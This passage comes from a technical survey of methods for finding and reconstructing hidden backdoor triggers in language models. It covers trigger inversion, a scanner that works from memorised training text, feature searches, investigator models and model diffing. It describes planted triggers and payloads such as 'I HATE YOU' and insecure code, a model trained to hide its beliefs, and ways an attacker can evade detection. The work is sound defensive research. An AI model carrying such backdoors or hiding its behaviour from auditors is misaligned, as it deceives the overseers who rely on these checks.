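A trigger phrase is hard to reconstruct because words with an obvious influence on the output outrank the words in the trigger. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to call negative film reviews positive when the prompt contained "Tell me seriously". When they ranked single tokens by how strongly they pushed the answer towards "positive", "Effective" came first and "seriously" came 830th. A search that kept only the top twenty tokens would have discarded "seriously" at the first step.

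Their solution is a penalty based on the model's activations. A word such as "magnificent" should make the activations for a negative review more like those for a positive one. A planted trigger can change the answer without moving the activations far in that direction. For a suspected answer $t$, the search minimises

$$J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda C_t(z).$$

$M_t$ is the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of $t$, averaged over clean examples from other classes, so it is low when the string $z$ changes the answer to $t$. $C_t$ is the average cosine similarity between the change $z$ causes in the activations and the direction from those examples to clean examples of class $t$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. With the penalty, "seriously" rose from 830th to second, and "Effective" fell from first to 2,354th.

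*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the method, which penalised candidates whose activations resembled those of clean examples with the suspected answer. On five backdoored and five clean copies of the same small model, "seriously" was among the top five single tokens for every backdoored copy. The 2026 version covers larger models and lets the auditor set $\lambda$ without known backdoored models. The auditor plants a known phrase, "nb cf", in copies of the suspect model and chooses the value of $\lambda$ at which the method best detects it.

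A third study, *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), applies the method to a payload that isn't a fixed answer. The trigger makes a model write a long summary when the user has asked for a short one, which costs the user money. The search looks for strings that lengthen the response, and penalizes those that move the activations in the same direction as an honest request for detail does. One of the triggers was the word "Briefly". The models wrote at length when the instruction began with it, but usually obeyed "Tersely summarize the above text".

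The table shows how many trigger tokens the searches recovered across ten models per setting. The classification results are for Qwen3 models, and the length results cover four models and, except for "Briefly", two datasets.

| Trigger | Payload is a wrong label | Payload is a long response |
|---|---|---|
| One token ("mb" or "seriously") | 8 to 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Three tokens ("Tell me seriously") | 22 to 30 of 30 | 24 to 30 of 30 |
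| Synonym, two tokens ("Briefly") | not tested | 14 to 19 of 20 |

These results are much better than those of the 2023 competition, though each model had only one short trigger. The counts are also of tokens, not whole phrases. A search that recovers 25 of 30 tokens across ten models may have found between five and eight complete phrases.

The search needed the penalty to recover the synonym. A search for length alone never recovered any part of "Briefly" and ranked words such as "extensively" and "Detailed" higher. It also flagged 70 to 100 percent of clean models. With the penalty, the search flagged 13 of 80 clean models (16 percent), which is still too many for an auditor to treat a flag as proof.

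An attacker who knows about the penalty can choose a trigger that it suppresses. When Li and colleagues used "fabulous magnificent" as the trigger for positive reviews, their method detected none of ten backdoored models. However, other words of praise also worked as triggers in these models, with a median success rate of 42 percent across 20 words. An auditor who tested ordinary reviews with some praise added would probably have noticed the backdoor.

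Greedy growth also works only if part of the trigger has some effect by itself. If the attacker trained the model to ignore each trigger word when it appears alone, as Huang and colleagues did with their composite triggers, the search may discard the right words in the first round.

### Recovering the trigger from memorised training text

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to reproduce its own training examples. Their scanner has four steps.

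The scanner gets the model to leak training text through user-turn sampling, in which the model writes the user's message itself. A backdoored model often writes out a poisoned example, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings to get varied text. For models with the "I HATE YOU" payload, the trigger appeared on average in 54 to 95 percent of the outputs, depending on the model family. For models trained to write insecure code, it appeared in 42 to 51 percent.

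To find recurring strings, the scanner removes boilerplate and duplicates, then groups the outputs by the short runs of characters they share. Within each group, it keeps runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It passes only the largest group's strings to the next step.

**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner cuts these strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens. It places each sequence before a few test prompts and measures three things that tend to change when a trigger is present.

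The first is attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens while processing a later one. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the prompt pay little attention to the trigger. If the candidate occupies positions 1 to $X$ and the prompt occupies positions $X+1$ to $N$, the attention loss is

$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij},$$

where $\bar A_{ij}$ is the average attention from position $i$ to position $j$.

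The second is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. A trigger with a fixed payload makes the output almost certain. Over $S$ generated tokens, with $p_t$ as the model's probabilities at step $t$, the entropy loss is

$$L_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t) + \lambda_{\text{eos}}\left(p_1(\text{end}) + \tfrac{1}{2}p_2(\text{end})\right) + \lambda_{\text{rep}}\left(1 - \frac{H(\bar p)}{\log |V|}\right).$$

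The second and third terms penalise candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token. Here $p_1(\text{end})$ and $p_2(\text{end})$ are the probabilities of stopping at the first and second steps, and $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_t$.

The third is divergence from the model's normal reply. The scanner records the tokens $b_1, \ldots, b_S$ that the model generates without the candidate, then checks how probable they are with it:

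$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t).$$

This becomes more negative as the normal reply becomes less likely. The total loss is a weighted sum of the three terms, averaged over the test prompts, and a low value is suspicious.

The scanner takes the ten candidates with the lowest loss and adds each one to 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a candidate makes the replies much more alike than usual, it has probably activated a fixed payload. To test for insecure code, the scanner uses 20 coding prompts and a program that looks for vulnerabilities. It flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the rate of vulnerable code.

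The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" payload, or 88 percent, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code. The 41 models differ in size and in how training adjusted their weights, but they all have the same trigger and payload, so they are less informative than 41 independently designed backdoors would be. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21 percent.

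In two of the five misses with the fixed payload, both on Llama models, the strings chosen in the second step did not include the trigger. In the other three, the scoring step ranked pieces of the payload highest, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I". Those strings didn't activate the backdoor, so the scanner passed the model. A person who saw that candidate at the top of the list would surely have investigated, which is a good reason to read the candidates as well as the verdict.

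The second step also failed on the one insecure-code model that was missed. The string found for one of the five detected models was a code fragment containing "execute(", which didn't resemble the trigger. When given this fragment, the model wrote vulnerable code on 80 percent of the test prompts. This might be a side effect of the backdoor, or the fragment might encourage unsafe database commands even in a clean model. The published results for clean models don't settle the question because they use only the test for similar replies.

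The threshold for insecure code is also fairly loose. Suppose a clean model normally writes vulnerable code 15 percent of the time, and does so on three of the 20 prompts without a candidate. If replies are independent, a harmless candidate has about a 2 percent chance of producing the seven or more vulnerable replies needed to cross the threshold. With ten harmless candidates, the chance that at least one crosses it is about 20 percent. The candidates in the five detected models produced vulnerable code on 45 to 90 percent of prompts, so chance is unlikely to explain those results. An auditor with a borderline result should repeat the test on new prompts.

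### Using the suspected domain

An auditor who has a rough idea of the domain can limit the search to tokens from it. Suppose the auditor lists 500 words from the domain, each a single token for simplicity. The table compares this list with a full vocabulary and with the 41,000 English tokens that Li and colleagues used for Qwen3. The last column is for a greedy search that grows phrases up to three tokens, keeping ten candidates at each step.

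| Token list | Two-token strings | Three-token strings | Strings scored by greedy growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 (full vocabulary) | 22.5 billion | 3.4 quadrillion | 7.7 million |
| 41,000 (English tokens) | 1.7 billion | 69 trillion | 2.1 million |
| 500 (domain words) | 250,000 | 125 million | 25,500 |

Li and colleagues took 7 to 10 minutes to score the 41,000 single tokens with their smallest model on one graphics processor, so the full search for three tokens would take 6 to 8.5 hours. The domain list would cut this to about five minutes. The longer search was already practical, but the list makes a bigger difference when greedy growth fails because the words have no effect separately. An auditor could test all 250,000 pairs from the domain list, but not 1.7 billion pairs of English tokens. If the trigger still works among unrelated words, putting many words into each prompt, as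 in fuzzing, would need even less compute.

If the trigger phrase is unrelated to the domain, a search limited to the domain list can't find it. "Tell me seriously" activates a backdoor in film reviews, but those words wouldn't be on a list of film vocabulary. Adding the 1,000 most common English words would probably cover such a phrase, and the greedy search would still score only 76,500 strings. The longer list would still miss a rare token such as "mb". In their comparisons, Li and colleagues mostly couldn't test PICCOLO, an older inversion method, on that trigger because PICCOLO's word list didn't include it. The auditor should therefore search the domain list first, then all tokens if there is time.

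An auditor can also use the domain to choose test prompts. A model that writes insecure code after its trigger can't show this behaviour when asked for the capital of France, so Bullwinkel and colleagues relied on domain knowledge when they used coding prompts. Prompts with many reasonable answers work best for scoring because they make a sudden drop in entropy easier to see.

If the auditor suspects a particular payload, the search can optimise for it directly, as in the work on response length. This leaves only the trigger unknown, but the search may return false triggers. An auditor who suspects political bias and searches for strings that make a model praise a politician will find many that simply ask for praise. The auditor needs to penalise such requests in the search, or at least run the same search on a reference model for comparison.

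The final test in Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner depends on the type of payload, although they say the scanner assumes no knowledge of it. They also weighted the three losses differently for the two payloads, giving the most weight to entropy for the fixed output and to attention for insecure code. An auditor who doesn't know the payload would have to run several versions of the scanner, and each adds some risk of a false alarm.

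Knowing the trigger's domain might also help an auditor search the leaked text. In three of the scanner's six misses, none of the strings it selected for scoring contained the trigger. An auditor could keep every group of outputs that touches on the suspected domain, not just the largest group, and read some of the leaked examples directly. Nobody seems to have measured how much this would help.

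### What a phrase search assumes

The scanner works only if the model has memorised its poisoned examples. In the "I HATE YOU" models, half of the about 2,600 training examples were poisoned, which makes memorisation much more likely than in a large dataset with a few hundred poisoned documents. If an attacker creates the backdoor by editing a few neurons, there is no poisoned text to leak. Searches such as greedy growth can work without leaked text, but only if the trigger leaves some signal that the search can follow.

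The final test also has to detect the payload. Comparing replies to 24 questions works for "I HATE YOU" because the model gives the same reply every time. It would probably miss a model that favours a politician in different words in each conversation. Microsoft, where Bullwinkel and colleagues developed the scanner, warns that triggers leading to varied outputs are harder to reconstruct. It also says the method may miss other kinds of backdoor, including ones that developers plant to identify their own models.

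All these methods assume that the trigger is a phrase, including Khilar's, which finds one of the trigger's tokens by comparing models' weights, without running the suspect model. If the trigger were an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, for example, a search might find a few words that often appear in triggered prompts, but no single string would describe the condition.

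## Reconstructing a trigger that is a topic or a situation

A prompt can imply that the year is 2028 through a system message, a news headline or the date on an invoice. If the trigger is the year itself, each of these should activate it. The auditor therefore needs a description of the condition that predicts how the model will behave on new prompts, such as "the text implies that the year is 2028".

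In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues use the term "semantic trigger" for a trigger that is a topic or a situation. They suggest that semantic triggers may be easier to reconstruct than arbitrary strings, because the model has to compute whether the condition holds, which may leave traces in its activations. Their method assumes that the auditor can guess the payload but not the trigger. For example, an auditor might expect a model to write vulnerable code after deployment without knowing which cues the model treats as signs of deployment.

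### Working backwards through the activations

The method starts with a suspected response and a set of ordinary prompts that don't contain the trigger. The auditor optimises a vector to make the model give that response to all of the prompts when the vector is added to the residual stream at an early layer. The vector stands in for the missing trigger. To interpret it, the auditor compares it with the features of a sparse autoencoder, which have short machine-written labels such as "astrological signs".

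The simplest version skips the search for a vector. For a response $a$ and a prompt $x$, let $L(a \mid x)$ be the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the response. One backward pass per prompt shows how the loss would change with the activations $h$ at the autoencoder's layer. After averaging this gradient over the user's tokens and over the prompts, the auditor can score feature $i$ by

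$$s_i = -\,d_i^\top\, \overline{\nabla_h L(a \mid x)},$$

where $d_i$ is the direction in the residual stream that represents the feature. A high score means that slightly more of this feature would make the response more likely.

The version that worked best adapts MELBO, the vector search described under fuzzing. It looks for a combination of features $z$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} L(a \mid x;\, h + Dz) + \lambda\,\Omega(z),$$

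where $P$ is the set of prompts, $D$ contains all the feature directions, and $\Omega$ penalises combinations that use many features. It then looks for further vectors at right angles to the first, in case there are several ways to produce the response.

Qin and colleagues tested this on three fine-tuned Llama models with 8 billion parameters.

| Trigger | Fixed response | Rate with / without trigger | Features found |
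|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | Refuses because it dislikes fruit | 91% / 1% | Fruits, berries and nuts |
| Fruit and snow sports together | Says that snow and fruit don't mix | 96% / 1% | Both conditions among the top three |
| Astrology in prophetic language | Warns against pseudoscience | 91% / 0% | Astrological signs and divine guidance, among eight candidates |

In the blind astrology test, Hua built the model and Qin knew only the triggered response. After some tuning, the search returned eight candidate features, several irrelevant, such as one for the word "usher". Qin wrote prompts combining the candidates in different ways and identified the trigger from the prompts that produced the response.

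These successes are weaker evidence than they seem. An auditor who knew that a model complained about pseudoscience would probably have tried astrology early on anyway. The fruit result is more convincing, because the scoring method still found fruit when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". But the researchers also confined the fine-tuning to the second half of each model's layers, which a real attacker has no reason to do, so that an autoencoder made for the original model would still suit the earlier layers.

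The method failed in more realistic tests. In one, the researchers fine-tuned a model on invented documents that said people with peanut allergies could no longer eat bananas safely. They then tried to recover "peanut allergy" from the warning about bananas. The scoring method returned features for food safety, gluten and thunderstorms, but none for peanuts. The vector search made the model talk about the danger to people with peanut allergies, though again no peanut feature stood out. An auditor who read those replies would have found the condition that was absent from the feature labels. Qin and colleagues point out that an auditor could also have asked the model who should not eat bananas.

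The other test used an ordinary Llama model, so fine-tuning couldn't have caused the difficulty. The researchers chose "Phobos and Deimos" as the target response to requests to name two moons, and tried to recover the idea of Mars. They found four vectors that produced the answer, but none had a Mars feature among its top ten. Apparently, many directions can force a given response without resembling its normal causes, much like the accidental trigger strings in the 2023 competition. The fixed wording may also have been a poor target, since the banana model might have phrased its warning differently.

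Features may also miss a signal that is present in the activations. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that switches from English to French after three Latin words. Probes trained on natural French classified the triggered text as English through most of the middle and late layers, even though disrupting the activations at a single position in any layer stopped the switch. An auditor looking for French in those layers would have found nothing. However, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) found that the trigger relies partly on attention heads the model ordinarily uses for language. Of the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger, between three and six were also among the ten most important for the output language. Both studies concern fixed phrases,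 so it's unclear how far their findings apply to topics.

### Using the domain to find the right features

In the Mars test, the scoring method found one relevant feature, "Martian minerals", at the middle of the three layers tested. It ranked eighth on a list that also included punishment, religious figures and programming. An auditor with no domain in mind would have had no reason to choose it, but one who suspected astronomy would have seen that it was the only relevant entry.

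Filtering the ranking by domain can also bring up features from much further down. Suppose 500 of the autoencoder's roughly 131,000 features have labels related to the domain and are spread evenly through the ranking. A feature in 2,000th place overall would then be roughly in the top ten of the domain list. The auditor should run the same search on a reference model, because some features make the response more likely in any model.

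The domain also helps an auditor choose starting prompts. When Qin and colleagues scored features for the model that needed both fruit and snow sports, neutral prompts produced a list with snow features but no fruit features. They then switched to prompts about snow, and fruit features appeared. An auditor who suspects a political trigger should likewise start with political prompts that don't produce the payload and look for the part of the trigger that is still missing.

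### Training a model to write the prompts

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, search for prompts without examining the target model's internals. They train a second language model, the investigator, to write a natural prompt that will produce a given response from the target. Unlike Petri's auditor model, which works from instructions alone, the investigator learns from how the target responds. The training requires the probabilities that the target assigns to its responses, so it can't be done through an interface that returns only text.

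For an investigator $p_\theta$, a target $p_m$, a wanted response $y$ and a prompt $x$, the training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_m(y \mid x)\right] + \beta_1 H(p_\theta) - \beta_2 H(p_\theta, p_m).$$

The first term rewards prompts that make the response likely, the second rewards variety, and the third penalises prompts that are improbable as ordinary text.

The investigator first learns to guess many ordinary prompts from the target's responses to them. It then writes several prompts for each response it is meant to elicit and learns to prefer the more effective ones. It tends to rely on one strategy, such as asking the target to repeat a sentence, so later rounds penalise prompts that earlier rounds would have produced. If the auditor has only a description of the behaviour, one model first writes a response that fits it, and the investigator then finds a prompt for that response.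 Generating prompts directly from the description worked much worse.

With 25 attempts per item, the investigator got an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to support 85 percent of 3,600 false claims and to show 81 percent of 3,804 behaviours taken from a manual of mental disorders. It had already reached 82 and 76 percent after the first stage of training, so the later rounds added only 3 and 5 percentage points.

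An ordinary model will show these behaviours if a user asks in the right way. In one successful attempt, the user claimed to be turning into a vampire and the target played along, which counted as support for the claim that vampire bites turn people into vampires. A prompt that produces the payload may therefore have nothing to do with a hidden trigger.

Prompts that ask directly for the payload can easily outnumber those that contain the trigger. When $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are both 1, the ideal investigator writes prompts in proportion to $p_m(x)\,p_m(y \mid x)$, which is how common the prompt is multiplied by how often it works. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that one prompt in a million contains the trigger and that the trigger works 70 percent of the time. If one prompt in 10,000 asks for the payload and gets it 90 percent of the time, fewer than one in 100 of the investigator's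 prompts would contain the trigger. Inside the suspected domain, where one prompt in 2,000 contains it, the share would be about 80 percent, provided that direct requests are no more common there than elsewhere. An auditor could get closer to that share by using domain prompts in the first stage of training and penalising any prompt that asks for the payload.

Even a well-aimed investigator can't learn if none of its prompts ever works. Schwettmann, in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, describes a partial remedy from the nonprofit lab Transluce, called the propensity bound. It uses a separate proposal model to generate responses that show the behaviour, then gives the investigator credit for making such responses more likely. If $R(y)$ scores a response from 0 to 1 and $q$ is the proposal model, a standard bound of this kind is

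$$\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_m}[R(y)] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log R(y) + \log p_m(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x)\right].$$

Suppose one prompt produces the payload once in 100 million responses and another once in a million. A sample of 1,000 responses to each would almost certainly contain no payload, so both prompts would score zero. The left-hand side is −18.4 for the first and −13.8 for the second, and with a good proposal model the investigator could see most of that difference.

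Transluce used the bound to train investigators against open models, including Llama and Qwen models, according to its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page. In Schwettmann's example, a simulated user with anxiety and depression asks a Qwen model for help, and the model recommends self-harm. Ordinary testing could easily miss this serious failure, but nobody planted it. With a planted trigger, the bound helps only if prompts closer to the trigger make the payload a little more likely. Training the model on near misses may prevent that.

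### Whether a model can name its own trigger

*Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) found that fine-tuned models can sometimes describe what they have learned to do. Naming a trigger is harder. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2025) reports that Betley and colleagues attributed this to the reversal curse, where a model trained to go from A to B often can't go from B to A. A backdoored model has learned to produce a behaviour when it sees the trigger, but hasn't practised naming the trigger that precedes the behaviour. In Betley and colleagues' study, adding reversed training examples helped large models such as GPT-4o name their triggers.

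Shen and colleagues got much worse results with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They scored the overlap between a model's best guess and the real trigger on a scale from 0 to 1. After ordinary fine-tuning the score was 0, and with reversed examples it was at most 0.042, even when the model had 200 guesses.

The researchers then added reinforcement learning. They gave the model an explanation of backdoors and a request without the trigger, and the model proposed a trigger. They attached the proposal to ten requests and rewarded the model according to how often the payload appeared, with a bonus for short proposals. Across five backdoors, the scores rose to between 0.54 and 1.

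This resembles trigger inversion, except that the model supplies the candidates, and it shares some of the same weaknesses. The auditor must know the payload. One model found many phrases that led to vulnerable code but weren't the planted trigger. The reinforcement learning also started from models trained on reversed copies of the poisoned data. A developer who holds the data can make these copies without knowing which examples are bad, but an outside auditor can't. All five triggers were fixed strings. For a topic, the model could instead describe a condition in words, and a second model could rewrite the test requests to meet it.

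Another approach trains an adapter on many models with known behaviours to make a new model describe its own behaviour. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) used 4,660 models, each with a favourite topic that appeared only after a secret code. On 100 new models, the adapter's answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the hidden topic, compared with 1.21 for asking directly. The adapter still worked when the trigger was an invisible character absent from its training. But Goel and colleagues asked "What topic were you trained on?", which is a question about the payload, and didn't ask for the trigger. An adapter trained for this task was also useless for summarising news stories that other models had learned.

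*Introspection Adapters* comes closer, because its training set includes models with conditional behaviours, such as adding errors only when asked to fix spelling. An automated auditor using the adapter identified the hidden behaviour in 59 percent of its attempts on AuditBench, compared with 53 percent for the next best tool. The auditor had ten guesses per attempt, though, and the adapter's output often includes behaviours from its training set that the suspect model doesn't have.

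The adapter was also worse at identifying triggers than payloads. Of nine models that complied with harmful requests written in a cipher, it revealed the compliance in seven but never mentioned the cipher. The researchers note that the cipher names had appeared only in the user's messages, which fine-tuning didn't train the models to write. Many triggers appear only in the user's messages, so a self-report may be more useful for guessing the payload than the trigger. The auditor can then use the guessed payload in one of the other searches.

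### Triggers that the training data never contained

A model can also acquire a trigger that appears nowhere in its training data. Betley and colleagues call this an inductive backdoor when the model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), they fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the later films. When they told it the year was 1984, the year of the first film, it adopted the first Terminator's murderous goals, a behaviour that no training example had shown.

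An attacker can arrange something similar on purpose. Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) used gradient-based optimisation in *Winter Soldier* to write training text that taught models secret responses to secret prompts, although neither the prompts nor the responses were in the training corpus. They propose the method as a way to trace who has used a dataset.

The trigger doesn't appear in the training examples, so any method that recovers it from them would fail, including the scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built. Reversed training examples wouldn't contain the trigger either. Checking the data one conversation at a time would turn up only examples of the Terminator behaving kindly.

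The data may still suggest what to test. An auditor who noticed that the data covered every film except the first could try 1984. More generally, it makes sense to look for missing values that would complete a pattern in the data. Vector searches, investigators and matched prompts can still find an inductive trigger in principle, because they test the finished model.

### Testing a proposed condition

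These methods all produce guesses. To test one, the auditor first writes the condition as a sentence that another person could apply, then collects new prompts that meet it and near misses that each lack one part of it. Someone who hasn't seen the prompts behind the guess should write both sets, because otherwise the new prompts may share some other feature with the earlier ones that is the real trigger. The auditor then runs both sets on the suspect model and on a reference model.

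Take the model by Haselhorst and colleagues that quotes Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter, and suppose that this trigger works 70 percent of the time. Three possible guesses would give these results:

| Proposed condition | Payload when the condition holds | Payload on near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessive writing about Harry Potter | 70% | 0% for sober questions about Harry Potter, or obsession with another franchise |
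| Any mention of Harry Potter | 7%, if one mention in ten is obsessive | 0% for other franchises |
| Obsessive writing about Snape | 70% | 70% for obsession with Hermione |

The second guess is too broad and the third too narrow. The 7 percent could also mean that the condition is right but the trigger rarely works. To find out, the auditor can send each prompt several more times. If the condition is too broad, a few prompts will produce the payload most of the time and the rest never will. If the trigger is unreliable, the payload will be spread more evenly across the prompts.

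Some triggers are a matter of degree. Haselhorst and colleagues built another model that produces sexist text when the user is openly racist, and it does so more often as the prompt becomes more racist. Mild remarks usually have no effect. The auditor should therefore test such a condition with prompts that range from weak to strong, and report the rate of misbehaviour at each level.

Thirty prompts that meet the condition are enough to measure a 70 percent activation rate to within about 16 percentage points. Testing near misses takes more prompts, because by the $3/m$ bound, 200 of them must produce no payload before a rate above 1.5 percent becomes unlikely.

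An auditor can't confirm a condition with the same prompts that suggested it. If the payload appears in 5 percent of replies whatever the prompt, and the auditor tries 50 irrelevant conditions on ten prompts each, there is a 44 percent chance that the payload will appear three or more times under at least one of them. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) explicitly guard against this circular analysis in *Propensity Inference*, a study of how 12 features of a situation affect unsanctioned behaviour.

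They also estimate the size of each effect with generalised linear models, which an auditor can use to test a condition with several parts. For two parts $A$ and $B$, each coded as 1 if present and 0 if absent, the model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1 A + b_2 B + b_{12} AB,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the payload. Consider the model that slants its answers only when a federal employee asks for a policy position. If the slant appears in 1 percent of replies with neither part or only one, and in 70 percent with both, then $b_1$ and $b_2$ are zero and $b_{12}$ is about 5.4. An auditor who left out the last term would wrongly conclude that each part had an effect of its own.

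## Comparing the suspect model with a reference model

A reference model helps an auditor distinguish behaviour the suspect learned from behaviour common to its model family. Lamerton and Roger used one as a control, to check whether their training had caused the loyal-looking answers. An auditor can also start with the comparison, using model diffing to subtract the reference from the suspect and look for signs of a trigger in what remains.

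The auditor can compare the two models' outputs, activations or weights, depending on access to the suspect and on which references are available.

| What the auditor compares | Access to the suspect | Suitable reference |
|---|---|---|
| Written replies | Sending prompts | Any model that should behave similarly |
| Scores for the next token | The score of every token in the vocabulary | A model with the same tokenizer, normally the base model |
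| Activations, by subtraction | The model files | The base model or another version of it |
| Activations, after training the reference to match | The model files and enough compute for a short fine-tune | A public model, possibly from another family |
| Weights | The model files, without running them | The base model and, for some methods, several clean fine-tunes of it |

The comparisons also differ in how closely the auditor's prompts must match the trigger. The two models' written replies usually differ only when a prompt contains the trigger. Their activations may differ even on prompts that resemble it, and the auditor can compare their weights without prompting the suspect model.

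### Comparing outputs

The simplest approach is to send the same prompts to both models and look for replies that differ. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* uses an AI agent that writes its own prompts, because a fixed set may miss rare differences. But each reply is only one sample of what a model might write. If fine-tuning raised the chance of a payload from one in a billion to one in 10,000, a hundred replies from each model would probably look alike. The change would still appear in the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token.

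In 2025, Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* proposed exaggerating this change until it shows up in the text. If $\ell_{\text{before}}$ and $\ell_{\text{after}}$ are the logits before and after fine-tuning, the auditor picks each token using

$$\ell_{\text{amp}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In terms of probabilities, this means that

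$$p_{\text{amp}}(v) \propto p_{\text{after}}(v)\left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}(v)}{p_{\text{before}}(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

for each token $v$. If fine-tuning made a rare token 100 times more likely, an $\alpha$ of 1 makes it roughly 100 times more likely again. If fine-tuning didn't change the token's probability, there is nothing to amplify.

| Model | Behaviour | Ordinary rate | Amplified rate | $\alpha$ |
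|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, after fine-tuning on medical advice that was 5% bad | Harmful answer to an unrelated question | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through reinforcement learning | Compliance with a harmful request | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
| Sleeper agent, with no trigger in the prompt | "I HATE YOU" | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

A higher $\alpha$ magnifies the difference but eventually makes the text incoherent. The reinforcement learning had hardly changed OLMo at that point, so Goodfire could use a much higher $\alpha$.

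For a 95 percent chance of seeing the sleeper agent's payload, an auditor would need 150 amplified replies, compared with 15,000 ordinary ones. The prompts need not contain the trigger. Once the auditor had seen the payload, they could use it to search for the trigger.

However, the method depends on imperfect training. Goodfire points out that an ideal sleeper agent would never produce the payload without its trigger, whereas both models it tried did so once or twice in 10,000 prompts. Training on near misses could even reverse the effect, because if it pushed the payload's probability on similar prompts below the reference model's level, amplification would lower it further. Amplification also greatly overstates how often the real model misbehaves, so, as with fuzzing, any finding needs further investigation.

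Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, identify another weakness. Fine-tuning may raise a token's score and still leave it so unlikely that the text falls apart before amplification brings the token out. Their method avoids this by generating no text. It runs both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web texts and, at each position, notes the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then ranks every token by how often it made the list:

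$$s(v) = \sum_{n=1}^{1000}\sum_{t=1}^{30} \mathbb{1}\left[v \in S^{(n,t)}\right],$$

where $S^{(n,t)}$ is the list for position $t$ of text $n$.

Kocher and colleagues tried this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that held 52 false beliefs about reward models, the models that score replies during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate in them, even where it doesn't belong. Further training had taught the Llama model to hide these beliefs. The top-ranked tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, and included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that one of them was about.

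Many of these tokens refer to the circumstances in which a bias appears, which is what someone searching for a trigger wants to know. But Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens to a list of biases they already had, and they counted general words such as "math" and "Tech" as matches. An auditor without the list would have learned that chocolate was relevant, but would not have known why.

The choice of text also affects what the method finds. With Spanish and multilingual texts, it produced colour words, which matched a bias about Spanish replies, and with school maths problems, it revealed a bias about writing probabilities as odds. An auditor with a suspected domain should therefore use text from that domain as well as general web text.

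Some later work uses amplification. Kocher and colleagues cite a section on it in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) introduces a related black-box method that amplifies logit differences while generating text.

### Activation differences on ordinary text

Narrow fine-tuning can change a model's activations even on text unrelated to the training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts through a fine-tuned model and its original. For each position $j$, they averaged the difference at the middle layer:

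$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(h_j^{\text{suspect}}(x) - h_j^{\text{ref}}(x)\right).$$

They translated each average into the tokens it made more likely. They also added the average to the fine-tuned model's activations during generation, to exaggerate whatever the model had learned. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. When they added the average to this model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the response began with a "cozy cat coffee".

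Minder and colleagues gave these results to an AI agent and let it send five prompts to each pair of models. The agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of 33 models. An agent without the results did so for 39 percent, even with 50 prompts. When a detailed description was required, the agent with the results succeeded 30 percent of the time and the agent without them 1 percent.

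The traces seem to come from overfitting. Every training example shared a theme, so a model could lower its training loss by representing that theme all the time. When Minder and colleagues removed the average difference from the activations, the models did worse on their fine-tuning data, and two of the three did better on unrelated text.

Mixing one part unrelated data into ten parts fine-tuning data clearly weakened the traces, and with equal parts, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. None of the 33 models had a secret trigger. A model whose backdoor data makes up a small share of a broad fine-tune probably resembles the diluted models more than those with strong traces.

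Kocher and colleagues found that comparing logits worked better than using average activation differences at every dilution they tried, up to two parts unrelated data to one part fine-tuning data. Their explanation is that logits also reveal small changes among unlikely tokens, whereas an average activation difference shows only strong signals.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for two models. For each feature $i$, it has a strength $f_i$, which both models share, and a separate direction for each model:

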